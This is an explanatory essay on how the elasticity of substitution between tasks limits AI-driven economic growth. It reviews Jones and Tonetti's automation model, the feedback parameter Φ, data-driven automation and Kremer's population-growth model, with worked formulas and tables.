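
Suppose cognitive work earns a third of all income and AI makes it a million times as abundant. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, output rises a hundredfold, since 1,000,000^(1/3) is 100, and more cognitive work would raise it further. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5 instead of 1, output rises by about 50 percent, and more cognitive work would add almost nothing.

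A commute works the same way. Someone who spends 20 minutes on a train and 40 minutes walking can save at most 20 minutes by taking a faster train. Even if the train took no time, they could make the trip only one and a half times as often. With σ = 0.5, tasks combine into output exactly as the legs of a journey combine into travel time.

### Essential tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe production as a large set of tasks. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, but the tasks are complements. A machine that reads X-rays can replace a person who reads them, but no number of X-ray readings can replace a conversation with the patient. In this section, σ measures substitution between tasks, which can be low even if machines completely replace workers in some tasks. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) also distinguishes substitution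 within tasks from substitution between them.

When σ is below 1, every task is essential, because output stays finite if even one task is in limited supply. A task that is both essential and scarce is called a weak link. The idea goes back to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that Kremer was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold.

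### The ceiling, step by step

Put all tasks into two groups. Let U be the output of the tasks that AI will make unlimited, F the output of the tasks that stay as they are, and u and f constants that reflect how important each group is:

Y^ρ = u × U^ρ + f × F^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the same kind of function as in the earlier example with land, and in a competitive economy each group's share of income again equals its output elasticity. If s is the share that goes to the first group, then

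s = u × U^ρ / Y^ρ

1 − s = f × F^ρ / Y^ρ

Now let U grow without limit. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so U^ρ shrinks to zero and only the second group remains:

Y_new^ρ = f × F^ρ

Dividing both sides by the old Y^ρ turns the right side into the second group's old share of income:

(Y_new / Y)^ρ = 1 − s

Y_new / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The constants u and f drop out, so the ceiling depends only on σ and a share of income that statisticians can measure. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

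| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 | infinite |
| All cognitive work | 1/3 | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 | infinite |
| All human work | 2/3 | 1.60 | 3 | 27 | infinite |
| Everything except 5% | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | infinite |

The first two rows are Jones and Tonetti's examples. When an input's share s is small, the gain from an unlimited supply is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work here means anything a remote worker could do with a computer, and they assign it half of labour's two-thirds share of income, or one-third of all income. Making it unlimited raises output by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (they print 18), 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and 238 percent at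 σ = 0.75.

With σ = 0.5, the formula also gives the two ceilings from earlier sections. Output can grow to at most 20 times its initial level when land has a 5 percent share, and research can increase by at most 15 percent when AI does 13 percent of the tasks.

The limit for infinite productivity is informative about finite increases too, because at low values of σ a modest increase in cognitive work brings output close to the ceiling. With σ = 0.3, doubling the amount of cognitive work raises output by 14 percent, most of the 19 percent that an infinite amount would bring. With σ = 0.5, where the maximum gain is 50 percent, doubling it raises output by 20 percent and a tenfold increase raises output by 43 percent.

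The formula also assumes that output of the remaining tasks stays the same, so it probably understates the gain. People who used to do cognitive work could move to those tasks. If they and their equipment were as productive there as those already doing the work, output of the remaining tasks would rise by half, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78 percent instead of 19. Some programmers would not make good electricians, so the gain would presumably be somewhere between the two figures.

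Cognitive work also includes research, and better technology could make the remaining tasks more productive year after year. The formula leaves that out. It gives a one-time rise in the level of output, with no indication of how long the rise takes or how fast the economy grows afterwards. (Research may have weak links of its own, such as chips for experiments.)

### Baumol's cost disease

The same limit appears in prices. Suppose σ is 0.5 and cognitive work, which earns a third of income, becomes ten times as abundant. Its price falls a hundredfold relative to everything else, so the ratio of spending on it to other spending falls to a tenth of its earlier level. Its share of income drops from 33 percent to 5. Even a huge further improvement in cognitive work then hardly affects output, because people spend so little on it.

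In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that when productivity rises in some industries, wages rise throughout the economy, and services whose productivity has not risen become more expensive. His best-known example was live music, since a string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, although the whole economy is getting richer. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* applies this to government, where higher wages raise the cost of public services and automating those services lowers it.

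Weak links can also raise pay for the people who do those tasks. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Since then, the number of radiologists has grown and so has their pay. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this to the many different tasks in the job. Automating three quarters of them can make a radiologist more valuable, but automating all of them would lower wages.

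Computing is an example of an input that became abundant. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but, as Jones points out, its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now everywhere.

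A fall is expected if σ is below 1, but this one is surprisingly small. Suppose computing power has grown a hundredfold since 2000 relative to other inputs. If σ were 0.5 and computers still did the same tasks, computers' share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to less than 0.05 percent. A fall to only 3.0 percent would imply a σ above 0.9.

A more likely explanation is that computers kept taking over new tasks, which raised their share while falling prices lowered it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes these opposing effects of better machines and of automation spreading to more tasks. Because automating more tasks raises the share, a falling share is decent evidence that σ is below 1. It is much weaker evidence for any particular value of σ, and the figures predate most of the spending on AI data centres.

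### How large σ is

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Nobody has measured substitution between all the tasks in an economy, so they start from estimates of substitution between capital and labour, which they treat as an upper bound. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms can cut back on tasks that people do and also hand some of those tasks to machines. The elasticity between capital and labour reflects both responses, while σ reflects only the first. If the elasticity between capital and labour is about 0.5, σ must be lower.

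Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, estimates a value of about 0.5 for capital and labour, using yearly data on output, inputs and incomes for 61 American industries from 1987 to 2021. The number of machines per worker can change because firms respond to prices, or because machines or workers become more or less productive. Data on inputs and prices alone cannot separate these causes, so every estimate needs an additional assumption.

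Young assumes that shocks to the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are uncorrelated with one another. He calls this assumption heroic and tests it by re-estimating the rest of his model with correlated shocks. His main conclusions hold, but because he takes the elasticities as given, the test provides little evidence on whether 0.5 is right.

Most other studies also find values below 1. Young cites a review by Gechert and colleagues of 3,186 estimates, three quarters of which are below 1. He puts its central figure at about 0.5 after correction for publication bias, while Jones and Tonetti cite a mean of 0.3 from the same review. A second review, limited to the United States, gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. If σ itself were 0.45, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 39 percent, and if it were 0.87, output would rise about fifteenfold.

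By Young's calculation, capital and labour can both have become more productive since 1987 only if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1.38. If it is 0.5, the measured productivity of capital must have fallen, even though machines have plainly improved. Task-based models can explain such a fall. As machines take over more tasks, the same amount of capital is spread across more of them, so each task gets less capital and the average unit of capital adds less to output. Anyone who finds this explanation unconvincing has a reason to suspect that the elasticity is higher, although very few studies have found values above 1.38.

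The main weakness of this evidence for forecasts about AI is that it concerns capital as a whole, and a warehouse does not replace workers in the same way as a language model. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) objects that capital includes far too many kinds of equipment to be informative about AI, and that the elasticity for a whole economy can differ considerably from that within a firm.

### Why substitution could become easier

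*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. Many optimists accept that σ has been low but deny that it will stay low.

One reason is that firms need time to reorganise. *AI and jobs* points out that the same technology can replace workers in one firm and complement them in another, depending on how each firm divides up its work. An elasticity measured before firms have adapted would then understate how much they can eventually substitute.

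Evidence from India supports this only in part. Peter and Ruane's *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability* studies Indian manufacturing plants after the tariff cuts of the early 1990s. Because the cuts were permanent and differed between products, they show how plants respond to lasting changes in relative prices. The long-run elasticity of substitution is well above 1 between eight categories of materials but below 1 between energy, materials and services, so plants did not easily substitute between these broader categories even when price changes were permanent.

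Mertens and Schoefer (2024), in *From Labor to Intermediates*, find that in Germany and 11 other countries, growing firms use less labour relative to the goods and services they buy from other firms. This fits an elasticity above 1. But a firm that dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company has replaced labour with a purchased service, even though people still do the cleaning. Labour can therefore be easy to replace within a firm but much harder to replace in the economy as a whole.

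New products could also reduce the need for scarce tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks and treat inventions as new ways of doing them. For example, a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil. They say a model in which new goods bring new tasks is worth exploring, though they expect it to yield many of the same predictions. But if people spent more of their time and money on things AI can produce without human help, the economy could grow a good deal before the remaining human tasks held it back.

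In 2025 Matthew Barnett argued that the elasticity of substitution σ between remote work and other work is far above 1, so AI that can do any remote job could raise output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that today's economy-wide elasticity cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. Suppose remote workers could easily take over tasks that earn 95 percent of income, but not the other 5 percent. Current data might well show easy substitution, because the 5 percent would become a constraint only after remote work had become far more abundant than it has ever been.

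The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify forecasting small gains. The last row of the table shows that output could still rise twentyfold at σ = 0.5, or 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. For the gain to stay below 50 percent, a hidden bottleneck would have to be either large or extremely hard to work around.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead accepts the low elasticity. It argues that once machines can do the scarce tasks, it no longer matters how poorly other tasks substitute for the scarce ones. It forecasts general-purpose robots that work about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

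That is right about tasks that now need people. In the formula, the share s would include all of them, and machines could then expand every task that human labour used to limit. Other weak links would remain, such as energy, which Bayesian Investor mentions. How much σ then matters depends on whether investment can increase whatever is still scarce. An economy short of power stations can build more, but one short of land still faces a ceiling if σ is low. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore mostly about how quickly machines will learn the remaining tasks.

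### A growing sector that replaces the scarce input

The Industrial Revolution may be a case of an economy escaping its weak link. *Explosive growth from substitution* bases this claim on a 2025 study of British economic history by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. Before 1800, most of Britain's food, fuel and raw materials came from land. Cities and small-scale manufacturing had grown for two centuries, but the limited supply of land held them back.

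From about 1750, population, wages and the capital stock all rose quickly, but land rents stayed almost flat. If land had remained as important as before, its growing scarcity relative to everything else should have made rents soar. *Explosive growth from substitution* infers that the economy had become less dependent on land, most plausibly because steam engines let coal replace wood, animal power and the fields that fed the animals. It considers this substitution enough to explain the acceleration in growth, even without other productivity improvements.

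Flat rents are good evidence that something relieved the shortage of land, though substitution by coal is not the only possible explanation. Britain also used land abroad by importing cotton, timber and grain, which the world as a whole cannot do. British growth accelerated but never came close to the 30 percent a year that some people expect from AI.

For AI, the parallel would be a sector that needs hardly any labour and grows until it makes up most of the economy. Whether it could do so depends on how well its products replace everything else. Suppose AI services start at 5 percent of the economy and grow by 30 percent a year, while the output of all other sectors stays constant. If people value a unit of AI services as much as a unit of other output, total output is about ten times as large after 20 years. If the two are complements with σ = 0.5, it is only 5 percent larger. Growth in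 the first year is similar in the two cases, at 1.5 and 1.2 percent.

But spending in the two economies soon differs. In the economy that grows tenfold, AI services make up half of all spending after 11 years. In the other, their share falls from 5 percent to 0.03 percent in 20 years because they become almost free. Rising revenue from AI is therefore better evidence of easy substitution than rising capability is. It is still far from conclusive, because computing's share of income also rose in the late 1990s before it fell.

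So far, labour has not lost economic importance the way land did. *Explosive growth from substitution* notes that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. Labour also has a far wider range of uses than farmland did, and some of the sectors that depend on workers, such as health care, take a larger share of spending as people get richer.

The AI sector may also need more labour than it appears to. People design chips, build data centres and run power stations, and *Explosive growth from substitution* found no serious attempt to add up labour's share along the whole supply chain. If that share were 40 percent, σ were 0.5 and machines could not do the work, the sector could grow to at most two and a half times its current size without hiring more people, however good its software became.

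## What happens as more and more tasks are automated

The gains in the previous section are finite because the set of tasks machines can do is fixed. But machines have been taking over new tasks for centuries, and each one raises the limit on these gains. Growth then depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks and whether they eventually take over all of them.

### Steady growth while people do fewer and fewer tasks

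Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a process that includes looms, steam engines and computers. One of their questions was how continuing automation fits with the steady growth of the last century. A stripped-down version of their model gives an answer. Let h be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose that one machine does as much of any automated task as one worker would. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, of 0.5, output Y depends on the number of machines K and workers L like this:

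1/Y = (1 − h)²/K + h²/L

Workers enter through L/h², which rises when h falls, because the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks and gets more of each one done.

Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. L/h² then rises by about 2 percent a year, as if every worker became 2 percent more productive each year, and in the long run the economy grows by 2 percent a year. For any σ below 1, the long-run growth rate is x/(1 − σ), where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

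With the saving and wear rates of the Solow example, labour's share of income settles at 65 percent. After 300 years people do only a twentieth of the tasks they did at the start, but those tasks have become so expensive relative to everything else that people still earn 65 percent of income. Steady growth and a steady labour share are therefore poor evidence that automation has stopped or that it doesn't matter.

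If all the remaining tasks were then automated at once, the formula would reduce to Y = K. Output would jump to 2.9 times its old level, and growth would rise from 2 to 15 percent a year with no further improvement in technology, as in the AK model. If machines also did all the research, no fixed input would be left. The earlier condition for an explosion, r > γ, would hold for any positive r, because γ would be zero. This is why Aghion and colleagues connect explosive growth with full automation of both production and research.

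Steady growth in this model also depends on a knife-edge condition, which is that x stays constant. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that growth can also be steady when automation is far from complete. In their model, which Jones and Tonetti build on, automation raises capital's share of income while improvements in existing machines lower it, and the two effects can cancel out.

### Three long-run outcomes

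What happens in the end depends on the last few tasks:

| People's share of tasks | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stops falling above zero | Falls to zero | Only as fast as people improve at their remaining tasks |
| Reaches zero at some date | Rises to 100% | Explosive |
| Shrinks forever without reaching zero | Settles in between | Steady or explosive, depending on the feedback |

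Capital earns nothing in the first row, even though machines do nearly all the work. This is because, as in Baumol's cost disease, a fixed set of tasks earns a smaller share of income as machines get better at them.

Jones and Tonetti list tasks they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Firms would still automate such tasks once machines could do them more cheaply than people, so even a machine a thousand times less productive than a person would take over the last task if wages rose high enough relative to the cost of machines. The first two rows therefore differ only in whether machines are useless at the last task or just very bad at it, which nobody can measure today.

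### How much past growth depended on automation

Jones and Tonetti go further than earlier work by trying to measure automation. In their March 2026 draft, they split American TFP growth into a part that comes from people and miscellaneous sources and a part that comes from machines improving faster than people. The machines' part counts only in proportion to capital's share of income. For private business from 1950 to 2023, in percent a year:

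TFP growth = people and other sources + capital's share × machines' lead over people

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Jones and Tonetti get the −0.1 by starting from the growth of labour's productivity in the production function, which was 2.3 percent a year. They estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, the concentration of workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, which leaves −0.1 points for people getting better at any given task. This is less surprising given that the official statistics already remove the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than one was in 1950.

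They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task after 1950. Capital's share of income, which was 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen to almost zero, and the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. They repeat the exercise for several industries:

| Sector | Automation frozen in | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
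| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 20% |

The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast in the frozen economy. They probably wouldn't have, as the draft acknowledges, because people have less reason to improve a machine they can't put to new uses.

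In the same model, switching a task from a worker to a machine adds nothing to growth by itself. A firm makes the switch when the machine costs the same as the worker, so it saves no money at first. All the gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti compare asking how much growth comes from automation to asking how much comes from new firms, which depends on how long Apple counts as new. In *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a seminar Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, Balsinde puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

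The weakest part of the evidence is the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, at intervals of about a decade. For private business, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. They rightly call this measurement heroic. If the true automation rate was half as high, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much.

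The result also depends on σ. Freezing automation would have eliminated 57 percent of productivity growth at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, so in the second case productivity would have fallen.

### A simulation of the next decades

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. The economy spends a constant share of output on research, and the resulting ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and therefore research spending. New ideas get harder to find, with λ set to 1 and β to 3, so r is 1/3. The population grows by 1 percent a year.

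The model has two settings. In the slow one, AI continues the pattern seen in private business since 1950, with machines' productivity at each task growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the fast one, the difference is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry.

With the slow setting, growth in income per person starts at 2 percent a year and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. (These figures don't quite fit together. A 13 percent gain by 2060 requires growth to average 0.3 percentage points above its starting rate for forty years, so growth probably reaches 2.5 percent well before 2075.) For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether people end up with 3 percent of tasks, none, or a share that shrinks forever, so we could not tell from this century's economic data which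 of these futures we were in.

With the fast setting, growth is about 6 percent a year in 2030 and nearly 10 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless humans always do some tasks, in which case growth eventually falls back. The simulation starts in 2020 with per-person growth of 4.2 percent a year, roughly twice the actual rate since then. So the result is better read as an explosion forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve at the pace of computers. If that began in 2030, income would become infinite around 2070.

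Jones and Tonetti regard the two settings as extremes and expect something in between. Jones also thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His example of a slow transformation is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 desert race.

### Φ, the strength of the feedback

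If people's share of tasks shrinks forever, whether growth explodes depends on a single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. To derive it, let g be the growth of output per person, q the growth of ideas, and x the automation rate. A 1 percent increase in ideas makes people 1 percent more productive and machines m percent more productive.

**Output.** As in the simple model, output per person grows because people improve and because they concentrate on fewer tasks:

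g = a × q + x/(1 − σ)

**Automation.** Machines take over tasks faster when they gain on people and when wages rise:

x = ((m − a) × q + g)/μ

The parameter μ measures how steeply the remaining tasks get harder for machines. When μ is 3.93, the cost-effectiveness of machines relative to people has to rise about 15-fold before the human share of tasks halves.

**Combining the two.** In the long run capital's share of income, s, settles at 1/(μ(1 − σ)), or 36 percent. Putting this into the two equations gives

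g = (a + m × s/(1 − s)) × q

**Research.** Ideas grow at r times the growth of total output, which includes population growth n:

q = r × (g + n)

Together these equations give

g = Φn/(1 − Φ), where Φ = r × (a + m × s/(1 − s))

If output per person doubles, the research and automation that follow multiply it by a further 2^Φ, so growth explodes if Φ is above 1, as in the earlier loop between output and research. With a at 0.5 and m at 4.13, the slow setting has a Φ of 0.95. The fast setting has an m of 9.96 and a Φ of 2.06. (The March draft prints μ as 3.46, which would make s 41 percent. Its other results require 3.93, the value it lists for a neighbouring parameter.)

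Long-run growth can be fast even when Φ is below 1. With population growth of 1 percent, a Φ of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year, compared with 9 percent for a Φ of 0.9 and 4 percent for 0.8. But the economy would take far more than a century to get close to 19 percent. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero for any Φ below 1.

The slow setting is also so close to the threshold that small changes in its parameters decide whether growth explodes:

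| Change to the slow setting | Φ | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 19% a year |
| β of 3.1, the estimate for the American economy in the journal version of Bloom and colleagues' study | 0.92 | 12% a year |
| β of 2 | 1.43 | Explosive |
| Capital's long-run share at its 2023 level, 42% | 1.16 | Explosive |

Φ also depends on the elasticity σ. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for estimating Φ from data, dividing a × q + x/(1 − σ) by the growth rate of total output. With their figures of 0.5 percent for people's improvement, 1.7 percent for automation and 3 percent for growth, Φ exceeds 1 when σ is above about 0.32. Most estimates of substitution between capital and labour are too uncertain to determine whether σ is above or below 0.32.

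An economy just above the threshold won't explode soon, though. The power law gives a rough estimate of the time to infinity, 1/((p − 1) × k). If Φ is 1.16 and growth starts at 2 percent, the wait is about 300 years. For the fast setting, the formula gives 23 years, but the explosion takes about 40 in the full simulation because the economy first has to work through the tasks that are hardest for machines.

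### How the figures changed

The slow setting itself was on the other side of the threshold a few months earlier. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in the slides *Past Automation and Future AI*, used a σ of 0.5:

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 134% | 87% |
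| Φ, continuing past patterns | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% |
| Income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% |

In the January version, growth explodes after about 178 years according to the simple formula. In the March version, continuing past patterns leads to an explosion only if machines eventually do every task. Yet the forecasts for 2040 and 2060 barely changed between versions, so they are much more robust than the claim about the long run.

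Jones's slides from May 2026 have slightly higher numbers again, with income 15 percent above trend in 2060. In the fast setting, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent in 2040, up from nearly 10. In a disclaimer at the start of their January draft, Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT data the "weak link" of their results and warn that better data could change them. They still describe the numbers in the March draft as preliminary.

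### Could automation go faster?

Responding on 11 March 2026 to the January figures, Coey objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model. A growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago, and its parameters come from decades when AI hardly mattered. He suggests several changes, some of which would matter much more than others.

He argues that AI may change research itself. It could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would raise λ or lower β. The table of Φ shows that a modest change of this kind would make the slow setting explosive. But Φ fell from 1.40 to 0.95 between January and March with little effect on the forecast for 2060, so this objection is stronger against the long-run result than against the prediction of slow growth in the coming decades.

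Coey also suggests adding digital workers that firms can accumulate through investment. This alone would change little, because firms in the model can already accumulate machines that perfectly replace people in the tasks the machines can do. Digital workers would make a difference only if they were better than existing machines at the tasks people still do.

His point about the direction of research is stronger. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. Real companies would put their best engineers on whatever is holding back production, because that is most profitable. Machines would then improve at the hardest tasks faster than in the past, which corresponds to a lower μ. Lowering μ from 3.93 to 3.79 is enough to raise Φ to 1, and the automation rate would rise too. But historical data should already reflect some of this, because firms had the same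 incentive in 1950.

People could also get better at the tasks they keep. In the model, their productivity at these tasks grows about 0.5 percent a year. If AI tools made nurses and electricians 2 percent more productive every year, output per person would immediately grow about 1.5 percentage points faster. Coey is right that the model leaves out this effect of AI tools, since each task is done either by people or by machines.

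Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. The 29 March draft doesn't mention him, but it includes the fast setting, which is not among the results listed in the January draft and partly addresses his complaint. The model still has only one kind of idea, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular.

Someone can also accept the whole model and simply expect a higher automation rate. The next table shows what different rates would mean if people improve by 0.5 percent a year and labour's share of income stays constant. (If the share fell because there were not yet enough machines for the newly automated tasks, growth would be lower.)

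| Automation rate | Time for the human share of tasks to halve | Growth per person, σ = 0.3 | Growth per person, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year | 41 years | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 4% a year | 17 years | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 15% | 21% |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 29% | 41% |

For the economy to grow 30 percent a year, machines would have to take over about half of the remaining human tasks every three or four years, some twelve times as fast as in the past. That sounds extreme for a process that has been so regular since 1950, but much less so to anyone who expects general-purpose robots around 2030. The historical rate reflects machines that took over tasks one at a time, while a general-purpose robot could learn nearly any job.

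Whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5 matters less here than the automation rate. The choice of σ changes growth by less than half, while the plausible automation rates differ by a factor of ten.

The data so far are inconclusive. The figures for private business end in 2023 and those for computers and software in 2017, so they contain almost nothing about recent AI. The automation rate has fallen a little since 2000 in the economy as a whole, but it has risen substantially in software.

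The speed of automation is also the main difference between Jones and Tonetti's model and the more optimistic ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their work with that of Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. But growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's fast setting, so the two groups disagree more about how long weak links persist than about whether they rule out an explosion.

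### Automation that runs on data

In all these models, ideas drive automation. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia replace ideas with data. They reason that an AI system needs examples of a task to learn it, and that many of these examples exist only as a by-product of people or machines doing the task. A law firm's old cases can train a system for legal work, and a self-driving car collects data whenever it drives. Production therefore creates data that improve machines, and the improved machines take over more production.

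Weak links can, surprisingly, lead to full automation. If tasks are strong complements, the economy has to keep performing the tasks that machines do badly, which generates data on them until machines eventually learn them all. If tasks are easy to substitute, production can shift towards the tasks machines already do well. The other tasks then generate little data, and people may keep doing them forever. Full automation follows if σ is at most 1/η, where η measures how strongly additional data raise machines' productivity.

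At any given moment, complementary tasks protect workers, because machines raise the value of the work people still do. But over time, this complementarity also leads to full automation, so wages rise at first and then stagnate. If some tasks are never automated, wages grow without limit.

Full automation can take a very long time. If the stock of machines is fixed, people's share of tasks falls as a power of time instead of by a constant percentage each year. Suppose the share is inversely proportional to time. If it halves in 20 years, the next halving takes 40 years and the one after that takes 80. By the end, machines could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because the computing needed to replace people is too expensive.

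If firms can build more machines, growth instead reaches infinity in finite time. An economy with a single task that machines can do shows why. Suppose its output is D^η × K, where D is the stock of data.

- If only data accumulate, dD/dt is proportional to D^η. The feedback exponent is η, so growth slows down whenever η is below 1.
- If only machines accumulate, output is proportional to K. The exponent is 1, and growth is at best exponential.
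- If both accumulate, data and machines eventually grow in proportion to each other, because both come from the same output. Output is then proportional to K^(1+η), and growth is singular for any η above zero.

Therefore, neither data accumulation with diminishing returns nor machine accumulation can produce a singularity on its own, but the two together can. *Data-Driven Automation* proves that they can in an economy with many tasks, even if the tasks are strong complements, returns to data diminish steeply and machines wear out quickly. Wear cannot stop the process because data don't wear out. As data accumulate, each machine produces more, until investment exceeds wear.

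The proof makes the strong assumption that enough data can make machines arbitrarily productive, which rules out tasks that need something no amount of data can supply. It also assumes that old data stays useful forever, which is doubtful where products and working methods change.

Data from one task can also help automate another, much as a language model trained on one kind of text gets better at others. If every task connects to every other through some chain of such spillovers, full automation follows for any σ and η, but it can still be very uneven. A core of closely related tasks may automate quickly and produce data that mostly helps tasks within the core, while people continue to do most of the work in other tasks. Markets don't correct this, because firms ignore the value of their data to others when deciding what to produce. When tasks are complements, faster progress would require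 putting more machines into the tasks with the least data before that is profitable.

The singularity may also be very far away. If η is 0.1, data must grow about a thousandfold to double the productivity of machines.

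## What economic history shows about inputs that became variable

For most of history, labour was an input that could accumulate. When harvests improved, more children survived, so the population grew with output, much as a stock of machines does. The past therefore offers some evidence of what happens when an economy can produce its own workers.

### More food, more people, the same income

Thomas Malthus described this kind of economy in 1798. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, writes its output as

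Y = A × P^α

where A is technology and P is population. Land is fixed at 1, and its output elasticity is 1 − α. Income per head is A/P^(1−α), which falls as more people share the same land. Population grows when income per head is above some level m and shrinks when it is below, so it settles where

A / P^(1−α) = m

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of land's share. With that figure, an invention that doubles A doubles income per head at first. The population then grows until it is eight times as large and income per head is back at m, which takes about four centuries at half a percent a year. A plague that kills a third of the population, as the Black Death did in Europe, raises income per head by about 14 percent until the population recovers.

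So labour was variable, but growth did not run away, and income per head did not even rise permanently. The elasticity of two thirds is below 1, so each round of feedback is weaker than the last, as in Solow's model but with people in place of machines.

### When more people have more ideas

Kremer adds one assumption, which is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however large the population is. Because everyone can use an invention, technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

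growth rate of A = g × P

growth rate of P = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α) = g × P/(1 − α)

Twice as many people now means twice the growth rate. The feedback exponent is 2, and population growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer also tries Jones's research equation, in which ideas can get harder to find. The population growth rate is then proportional to P^(λ − γβ), where γ is land's share, so it rises with population if r is greater than γ. The condition for an explosion was the same in the earlier loop between output and research, but here output goes to raising children instead of funding research.

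One objection is that China and India had huge populations without leading the world in invention. Kremer replies that ideas spread, so Belgium can draw on the inventions of at least as many people as Zaire can. He also accepts that poorer people may invent less. But with a land share of one third, a larger population would reduce total inventions only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income.

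### Testing the model on world population

Kremer's population figures start a million years ago. For the last 12,000 years, they come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The table compares population growth after each date with the straight line Kremer fitted to the whole series. On that line, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

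| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth afterwards | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

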